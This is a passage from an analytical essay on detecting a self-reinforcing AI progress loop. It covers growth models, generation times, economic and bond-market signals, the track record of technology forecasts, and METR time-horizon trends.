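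Defenders of the hyperbola answer that bad data can't explain how much growth rates have risen over the whole of history. They add that random shocks, like those in Roodman's model, would make growth look jumpy even if the underlying trend were hyperbolic.

Both sides seem to be partly right. If an ancient population estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the average growth rate over the next 5,000 years is off by about 0.014 percentage points, which is tiny compared with the twentieth century's 1% or 2% a year. Over 500 years, the same error shifts the rate by 0.14 points, well above the roughly 0.04% a year that Yakovenko estimates for growth before 3000 BCE. The data can therefore show that growth accelerated overall, but not whether it did so smoothly from one ancient century to the next.

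Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) counters that statistical error makes a reliable date almost impossible to estimate. In Yakovenko's fit, population grew faster than exponentially from about 3000 BCE, then switched around 1693 to a much steeper curve, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The earlier curve, fitted to data from before 1700, reaches infinity in the year 3130. Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error, in which someone in 200 BCE extends the growth that followed the invention of farming and expects today's population by the year 1000.

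## Signs of a self-reinforcing loop, and how much warning they give

In 1970, birth rates were a better guide to future world population than the population curve. Two curves that have matched so far can have different causes, and those causes may show which curve will continue. For AI, the cause to look for is Good's loop, in which better machines do more of the research that produces the next machines.

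### How much time a loop leaves

The simplest model of such a loop is

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε),

where A is the ability of AI systems, k is a constant, and ε is the strength of the feedback. This is Sandberg's equation with φ written as 1 + ε, so growth is exponential if ε is 0 and hyperbolic if ε is above 0. The percentage growth rate is kA^ε.

Every time A doubles, the growth rate is 2^ε times higher, so the next doubling takes only 2^(−ε) times as long. If the current doubling takes a time D, the later ones take D × 2^(−ε), D × 2^(−2ε) and so on. These times add up to

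time left = D/(1 − 2^(−ε)).

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Then 2^(−ε) is 0.9, so ε is about 0.15, which is quite weak feedback. The formula still reaches infinity in ten times the current doubling time, or 40 months if a doubling now takes four months.

An observer would need much of that time to detect that the doublings were getting shorter. The table below assumes the same noise as the earlier example, with 15 new AI systems every two years and errors of half a doubling. Measurement starts when a doubling takes four months. The shortening counts as detectable once its expected size reaches two standard errors, which gives the observer an even chance of detecting it.

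| Each doubling is shorter by | Time left at the start | Doublings needed to detect it | Time needed to detect it | Time left then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 months | 20 | 73 months | 327 months |
| 5% | 80 months | 11 | 34 months | 46 months |
| 10% | 40 months | 8 | 23 months | 17 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 7 | 15 months | 5 months |

At 10%, it takes about 26 months to reach an 80% chance of detecting the feedback, which leaves 14 months to respond. Stronger feedback is easier to detect but leaves a smaller share of the time for a response. Data from before the start would help if the doublings were already getting shorter then.

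### What sets the strength of the feedback

Observers might get more warning by estimating ε directly from how research works. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, explains how economists do this. They start from the economist Charles Jones's model, in which the level of technology, A, improves at the rate δL^λA^(1−β). L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find.

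Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A is the efficiency of its software. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's formula gives ε = λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ > β, meaning that extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it.

Small differences in λ and β can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8 instead, each takes 7% longer. Economists would have to measure both exponents precisely to tell these cases apart. The model also leaves out gains in intelligence and covers only gains in software efficiency, which amount to more copies of the same researcher.

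While people still do part of the work, the loop is weaker than this formula implies. If 10% of the work must go at human speed, even infinitely fast machines can make research at most ten times faster. The share of research that still needs people is therefore worth tracking, and AI companies have begun to publish measurements of it.

### Generation time

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in steps. They train a system, use it in their research, and then train its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

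Suppose A starts at 1, and k and ε are both 1. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each unit of time is instead one generation, which adds A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. Bigger gains per generation wouldn't change that, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period as long as they can't get shorter than some minimum.

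To reach a singularity, generations must shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 as long, all the generations fit into about 100 times the length of the first, and A becomes infinite within that time even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

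Doubling times can therefore be misleading. In the sequence that runs from 1 to 3.3 million, they shrink toward zero even though the generation time never changes. The formula for the time left holds only while generations can keep getting shorter. Suppose that in the 40-month example each generation doubles A and takes at least a month. The doubling time reaches one month at about month 30 and stays there. Nothing special happens at month 40, but by then A is growing about 4,000-fold a year.

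According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth could quite plausibly start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as machines shortened the time between generations, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it within seconds, but that improves only a small part of the whole. Better ways of training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

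Economic models have tended to equate faster-than-exponential growth with hyperbolic growth, because any ε greater than 0 in the equation above leads to infinity in finite time. Some continuous equations fall between exponential and hyperbolic growth, but they form a narrow class. If dA/dt = A × log A, for example, growth is double exponential and A is finite at all times. When improvement comes in steps, growth that is faster than exponential but always finite is the normal case. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

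No measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because that depends on how the loop behaves later. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. A generation is hard to define, because companies improve their data, tools and training methods on overlapping schedules, but the reports would still be useful. A falling generation time would reveal a cause of acceleration, and a minimum would show where the acceleration might end. A loop that doesn't lead to a singularity is not necessarily safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

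### Nordhaus's tests

People outside the AI companies can look for effects of the loop in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a set of tests and applied them to the United States. The cost of computing had fallen by 53% a year since 1940 without making the whole economy accelerate. Nordhaus explains that growth speeds up only if computers can replace workers easily enough for the economy to shift toward its fastest-improving part. Otherwise, the slowest-improving parts limit overall growth.

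Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity. In his model, that happens when about 80% of income goes to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of these tests every month. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the lab's July 2026 ratings.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result, with data to 2012–2014 | Stanford's rating |
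|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | no acceleration | neutral |
| Capital's share of income heads for 100% | up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | strong evidence |
| Information technology's share of capital heads for 100% | rising slowly | mild to strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | decline slowed to 0.5% a year | not included |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | grew slightly slower than output | not included |
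| Wages grow faster | growth slowed to 1.1% a year | not included |

A seventh test, of whether consumers were shifting their spending toward fast-improving industries, was also negative. In the published version (2021), Nordhaus replaced the tests of prices and wages with two new ones. For the first, he examined how easily capital replaces labor, and the result was ambiguous. For the second, he looked for a surge in productivity that official statistics were missing, and he found no sign of one.

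Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future. Capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information technology would take more than a century to dominate. He called the first projection primitive. It assumes that capital's share will keep rising at a steady rate, but a self-reinforcing loop would make it rise faster and faster.

Stanford's twelve indicators include several new ones, such as electricity generation. In July, two of the twelve showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence, and six were neutral. The lab found "no decisive evidence" overall. It compares each series with what chance would produce if the series had stopped trending in 2010, so an old trend that continues counts as evidence. Both strong ratings went to series that were continuing old trends. The most direct measures, growth in output and productivity,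 were neutral.

These results are good evidence that the American economy had not begun to grow explosively by mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about whether a loop is running inside a few AI companies, because new technologies can take decades to affect national productivity, as steam and electricity did.

### Interest rates

Investors may react before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that they would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to pay more. In the simplest version,

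r = ρ + m + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer. If ρ is 1%, m is zero and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%.

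Chow and colleagues found that high real interest rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. This is only a correlation from a few decades of overlapping data, but survey data from 89 countries led to similar results. In their original post, they took the low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds to mean that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong.

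Real interest rates rise only slightly if investors give an AI transformation a modest chance. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) models two extreme outcomes: "doom", in which humanity dies out, and "bliss", in which people become so rich that financial assets no longer matter. A bond is worthless to its owner in either case, so no one can tell from its price which outcome investors are allowing for. By the paper's formula, a 10% chance that one of the two happens within ten years raises the ten-year real rate by only about 1.1 percentage points.

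The American ten-year real rate rose by about one percentage point in the year to November 23, 2026, reaching 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. As recently as March, Halperin discussed on a podcast why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

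But Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the rise, which is that the economy is strong and spending on AI is adding to demand. By October, two-year yields had risen 1.17 percentage points that year, and 30-year yields only 0.49. If investors had come to expect explosive growth a decade away, long-term yields should have risen more than short-term ones. So AI probably helped raise rates, but mainly through current spending on data centers.

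Investment by large technology companies might be a sign of a self-reinforcing loop. The five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Investing despite that risk is strong evidence that their managers expect such growth, but the managers could be wrong.

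### How bond markets react to new AI models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) try to isolate the effect of AI news by studying government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Chow and colleagues' argument suggests that impressive releases should raise yields, but yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points.

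The falls came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release either lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance they gave to doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. Either effect would be an odd response to good news about AI.

Other economists think yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026),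 distinguishes between kinds of households. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had used a different model and predicted that rates would rise substantially.

The type of model released also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors seem to respond to AI news, but until economists agree on whether an approaching transformation should raise or lower interest rates, neither a rise nor a fall is a clear warning.

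### Four-year and one-year doublings

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, close to Nordhaus's threshold and far above today's rate of roughly 3%.

The feedback equation shows how much warning the four-year doubling would give. If each doubling takes q times as long as the last, the one-year doubling starts 3/(1 − q) − 4 years after the four-year doubling ends. On the hyperbola that world output roughly followed until 1973, q is about 0.71 and the gap is about six years. If q is 0.5, the gap is two years, and if q is 0.25, there is no gap. Below 0.25, the one-year doubling starts before the four-year doubling ends, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's definition.

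A four-year doubling of world output would be a clear sign, since nobody could mistake 19% annual growth for noise. But by then AI would already have transformed much of the economy. Growth could also accelerate so suddenly that a four-year doubling never happens.

### Whether there can be a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no sign will make people agree in time that such AI is close. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm mainly lets everyone know it is socially acceptable to react. He expected no equivalent for AI, because experts would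 keep disagreeing about what each advance meant.

Yudkowsky added that even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction unlikely, three years before he produced one. But Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, and some people who understood the mechanism did foresee what was possible. The physicist Leo Szilard had conceived of the chain reaction in 1933 and took it much more seriously than Fermi did, though he couldn't convince everyone else.

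The signs available so far mostly support Yudkowsky. Economists can read the same move in bond yields as good or bad news about AI, and Stanford's strongest indicators continue old trends. Christiano's four-year doubling could work as an alarm, but it would come late. But people can change their minds without an alarm. American forecasters raised their estimates of productivity growth in the late 1990s, although it took them about four years.

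Governments could also create an alarm by agreeing in advance on what they would do if, say, generation times fell below a certain length. This would address the social problem that Yudkowsky describes, since nobody would have to be the first to react. It would work only if companies reported the figures honestly, and a threshold sensitive enough to give early warning would sometimes cause false alarms, but waiting for proof could be worse. In the 40-month example, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would have to start by month 16, about seven months before it had even a 50% chance of detecting that the doublings were getting shorter.

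## Extrapolating a trend, and the record of misjudged growth

A government that acts before it has proof is relying on a forecast, and the simplest forecast extends the past trend. Von Foerster used that method to predict when the human population would become infinite. But forecasters who expected growth to stop have made mistakes just as large, and many could have caught them with data they already had.

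### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, knew how much solar capacity the world was installing each year. In early 2016 it projected that the world would add about 50 gigawatts a year, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). In 2025 the world added 634 gigawatts, almost 13 times as much.

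Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?* (2016) found that the International Energy Agency's five-year forecasts for renewable energy consistently showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady at the lower rate, but growth had increased every year for a decade. Each new projection for solar started from the latest, higher figure and then went flat again.

Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, concludes that the agency treated government policy as the main, and perhaps the only, cause of growth. Its central scenario assumed roughly constant policies, so it wasn't strictly a forecast. But Koomey finds it inconsistent even under that assumption, because solar panels had become 20% to 25% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production. If the world had 400 GW in 2017 and added 100 GW a year for 20 years, the total would grow sixfold,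 or 2.6 doublings, and panels would cost about half as much. It is hard to see why annual additions would stay flat while prices fell that far.

The agency could also have compared its old forecasts with the actual results. If a forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, ten in a row will all be too low only about once in a thousand tries.

Extending solar's growth curve would instead have produced forecasts that were too high. Farmer and Lafond extended it in an appendix, and their projection had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. According to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026), solar met around 9% of electricity demand in 2025, which is a much smaller share of all energy. Growth in yearly installations fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Extending the average growth rate of those three years, about 40%, would have given a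 forecast of about 930 GW of new installations in 2026.

The IEA now expects 547 GW of new solar in 2026, the first yearly fall in over a decade, as Øvrebø reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 753 GW it forecast in early 2025, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). The fall is mainly because China began making solar producers sell their power at much lower market prices. The IEA was therefore partly right about policy, and in October 2025 it had expected a slight slowdown from 2026, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports. Its mistake was that every year, it had expected growth to stop without a specific reason for that timing.

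### AI test scores

Forecasts of AI progress have also been too low more often than too high. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI tests. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their predictions with the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does the same for a survey in which 421 people predicted end-of-2025 scores. The table gives results from both. Scores in parentheses include o3, a model OpenAI announced around the time of the survey.

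| Test | Forecast for | Score when forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | end of 2025 | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
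| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | end of 2025 | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |

The miss on MATH is the best known. It was partly a matter of timing, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast fell due. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group with a good forecasting record to predict the score for 2026, and even with four more years, that group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%.

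The forecasters had almost no trend to extend, since few people had tried the test. They could have looked at how quickly scores had risen on other new tests. One of Steinhardt's readers pointed out that the best score on a language test called LAMBADA went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A single example chosen afterwards proves little, but a list of such cases would have justified a much wider forecast range. The contest's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. On images altered to fool AI systems, however, scores rose more slowly than the forecasters had predicted.

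The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes similar results from a larger tournament in 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier contests. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI made on four measures, and specialists had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of these outcomes, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

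The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions with known answers, neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts did better than a rule that extended the current trend. However, many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules.

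By 2025 forecasts of test scores had improved, though some were too high. The widely read scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Participants in Epoch AI's survey were further off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They underestimated revenue growth even though most of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task within about fifteen years.

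Experts have recently underestimated time horizons too. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. The forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's trend from 2019 to early 2025, so the experts had in effect extended an old rate. Also calculating the doubling time from the latest year alone would at least have shown that the two rates differed.

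### Growth judged too high

Forecasters who extend a trend too far can make even bigger mistakes, because their errors compound. This table shows four cases.

| Quantity | Trend or forecast | What happened | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | doubles every 100 days (1998) | doubled about once a year | 250-fold after three years |
| US electricity use | grows 7% a year (to 1973) | grew about 2.3% a year | 1.6-fold after ten years |
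| Processor clock speed | about 29 gigahertz by 2016 (made in 2001) | about 4 gigahertz | 7-fold after fifteen years |
| Airliner speed | doubles every 15 years (1936–1958) | no lasting increase | 22-fold by 2026 |

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days appeared in a 1998 report by the US Commerce Department, and telephone companies laid huge amounts of cable to meet the expected demand. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked the claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and found that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. The faster rate had been roughly right in 1995 and 1996, so people were repeating an outdated measurement. Working out what it implied could have made them suspicious. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year, so if the number of users doubles in that time, each user has to send and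 receive more than six times as much data.

American electricity companies had much better data, including decades of steady growth. They assumed electricity would stay cheap, but fuel prices jumped after the 1973 oil crisis and customers used less than the companies had planned for. The companies lowered their forecasts year after year, but for years the forecasts were still too high. A list of past forecasts would have exposed these overestimates as easily as the IEA's underestimates of solar growth.

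For processors, the missing information was about heat. Each new generation of chips had smaller transistors that ran at a lower voltage, so engineers could raise the clock speed without overheating them. By about 2004 they couldn't lower the voltage much further, because too much current leaked through the transistors. Intel canceled a planned 4-gigahertz processor that year. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so a forecaster who treated clock speed and transistor count as one trend in "computer power" would have missed the break. Someone who plotted the watts each chip used could have anticipated the problem.

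Airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. In the 1960s many people in the industry expected supersonic planes to take over long routes anyway. Concorde, which flew from 1976 to 2003, showed that airliners could fly at twice the speed of sound, but few passengers would pay for the fuel. A forecaster needed to ask what each further doubling of speed would cost, as well as whether engineers could achieve it.

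### Ends called too early

A forecaster who knows about a limit can still be badly wrong about when growth will reach it. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. The American peak came on time and made him famous. But Sandberg and colleagues describe repeated later predictions that world production was about to peak, while it kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and reasonably assumed that oil is finite.

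The oil forecasters mistakenly treated the amount of oil worth extracting as fixed. Hubbert's world forecast assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels, and the world has since pumped more than that. Higher prices and new methods such as fracking made more oil worth extracting, and in 2018 American production passed its 1970 record. Forecasters could have checked whether estimates of the total had grown with each revision. If the estimates had grown, the latest one was probably too low as well.

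Predictions that Moore's law would end, meaning that the number of transistors on a chip would stop doubling about every two years, often had a similar flaw. Engineers correctly identified the limits of their current method, and then someone found another. They were right that progress would get harder, but it continued for decades after they expected it to stop. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling every two years from there gives 109 billion in 2022, when Apple sold a processor with 114 billion. That processor was two chips joined together, though, and Intel had said in 2015 that its own doublings were taking closer to two and a half years.

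The historian Derek de Solla Price applied an S-curve to science itself in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Science had been doubling every 10 to 15 years for centuries. Price observed that if it grew another hundredfold, there would be more scientists than people, and he thought it had probably passed the midpoint of its S-curve in the 1940s or 1950s. His limit was real, but at the doubling rate he gave, science would take 66 to 100 years to reach it, because growing a hundredfold takes 6.6 doublings.

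Price put the midpoint of his logistic curve close to his own time, as many people do when they fit S-curves to unfinished growth. After the midpoint of such a curve, a quantity can at most double. Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz estimated in 2015 that the scientific literature had grown by 8% to 9% a year from the period between the world wars to 2010. They inferred this from the works cited in later papers, which probably exaggerates growth because scientists cite recent work more. In 2021, with Robin Haunschild, they counted publications directly and found average growth of 4.1% a year since the seventeenth century. Even at that rate, the yearly output of papers grows more than sevenfold in 50 years.

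### Forecasting rules tested on 62 technologies

Individual cases can't show how often extrapolation works. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested six forecasting rules by applying them at each year using only the earlier data, as Farmer and Lafond later did.

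Under one rule, a general version of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage every year. Under another, Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. A third uses only the current year's production, and the other three are variations or combinations. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

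Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production nearly always grew exponentially, and the two laws then give the same forecast. Their forecasts diverge when production growth changes, as it now has for solar power. Total solar capacity tripled in the four years to early 2026, doubling every two and a half years. At Koomey's cost decline of 20% to 25% per doubling, costs would fall by 9% to 11% a year. If the world now adds a constant 600 GW a year to its 3,000 GW, the next doubling takes five years, and by Wright's law costs fall by only 4% to 6% a year. Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling at the earlier rate.

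The accuracy of a forecast depended about ten times more on the technology than on the forecasting rule. Costs of beer, refined sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to predict, while solar power was harder. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error is therefore a factor of two after about a decade and a factor of five or so after two decades.

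Electricity from large solar plants usually costs about two thirds as much as electricity from home systems, so the equivalent 2020 forecast for large plants is 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the actual average for new large plants at 5.7 cents. This was well inside the range, which makes the forecast a good one for a technology that had recently been getting more expensive.

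These results apply to costs, and may not carry over to what technologies can do. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used catalogs of 1.74 million electronic components to track 29 capabilities, such as memory speed. They counted a year as an advance if the best components improved by more than about 26%. Of these advances, 78% lasted only one year. In the three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement on average. Extrapolating from such a jump will therefore usually overestimate later progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities, and found that forecasts using data on products and competition as well as past advances were no more accurate than forecasts using past advances alone.

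### Whether the famous cases are typical

People retell forecasts that failed spectacularly, so a list of famous cases can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail. For example, few people share charts of the IEA's projections of total energy demand. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University examined the agency's long-term outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and wrote in pv magazine that these projections had been largely accurate.

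Broader collections of forecasts appear more reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were consistently biased. Many of the questions covered only hours or days, so the results are weak evidence of how well people forecast growth over decades.

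The collections of technologies aren't random samples either. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of unbroken data, which leaves out products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond removed technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen. Both choices probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it would be for a new technology. Predicting which inventions will succeed at all is even harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review*'s lists of coming breakthroughs were poor forecasts.

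The famous cases still help show how forecasts go wrong. Forecasters can predict an end to growth without good evidence that it is near, as with solar power and Price's S-curve, or extend a trend without asking what has kept it going, as with clock speeds and airliners.

### How wide a forecast should be

Most forecasters make their ranges too narrow. For example, Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that superforecasters, in their first round of forecasts for the 2022 tournament, gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. The best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

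For a series with enough history, the random-walk error formula gives a starting width for the forecast range. A forecaster takes the logarithm of the series, calculates the yearly changes, and finds their average and typical fluctuation. Real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, so it is sensible to double the predicted squared error. This table does so for a quantity that has grown by 40% a year on average for 12 years, with noise of about 20% a year. The values are multiples of today's level.

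| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about a two in three chance | Range with about a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 0.75 to 5.1 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 2.3 to 12 | 1.0 to 28 |
| 10 | 29 | 7.6 to 110 | 2.0 to 420 |

Even after 12 years of rapid growth, the wider range for five years ahead runs from no growth to 28-fold growth. If a forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, misjudging the trend adds as much to the expected squared error as all future shocks combined.

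The range must be wider still if the forecast depends on conditions outside past experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much wider for Wright's law and tests the method on 51 products. If production grows twice as fast as it did before, the part of the expected squared error that comes from misjudging the trend roughly quadruples.

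Forecasters should then test the method on past data, as Nagy and colleagues did, and count how often the actual result fell outside the forecast range. If results fall outside a 95% range much more than one time in twenty, the range is too narrow. When a series is too short to test this way, as MATH was in 2021, forecasters can use the errors from similar series.

Disagreement among experts is a poor measure of uncertainty, because experts may share the same assumptions. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares forecasts built from past costs with scenarios from a UN climate panel database. The forecasts were substantially more uncertain than the spread of the scenarios suggested. For solar power, 85% of the scenarios had costs above the median forecast.

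All of this assumes that the trend continues, so a forecaster also needs to allow for a break. If nothing else is known, a forecaster can crudely assume that today is a random moment in the trend's lifetime. A trend that has lasted n years then has an n/(n + t) chance of lasting another t years. For a 12-year trend, the chance of five more years is 12/17, or 71%, and the forecaster should spread the other 29% over slower and faster growth. A forecaster who knows of a limit, or knows what drives the growth, should adjust these odds. But even the crude rule would have helped with processor clock speeds. They had been rising for 30 years in 2001, so the rule gives a one in three chance of a break by 2016. The industry forecast 29 gigahertz without allowing for one.

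## Whether AI progress sped up in 2025 and 2026

METR's trend of time horizons doubling every seven months covered about six years when it was published in March 2025. By the crude rule for how long trends last, it had a 78% chance of lasting another 20 months, but it seems not to have lasted. The best system that spring had a horizon of about an hour, which at the old rate would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours that month. They used new, harder tasks, and a single horizon estimate is often off by a factor of two, but those errors probably can't explain a nearly fourfold gap.

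AI systems therefore improved faster than the old trend, at least on software tasks. It is harder to say when the pace changed, what changed it, and whether it is still rising.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR put the doubling time at about seven months in March 2025, a little over four in January 2026, and about 3.6 in November 2026. Between the first two estimates, METR changed its tasks and its starting date as well as adding new systems, so the drop between them does not by itself show that progress sped up. The January update makes it possible to separate these effects. The table gives the doubling time in days.

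| Systems included | Old set of 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(The top right figure uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

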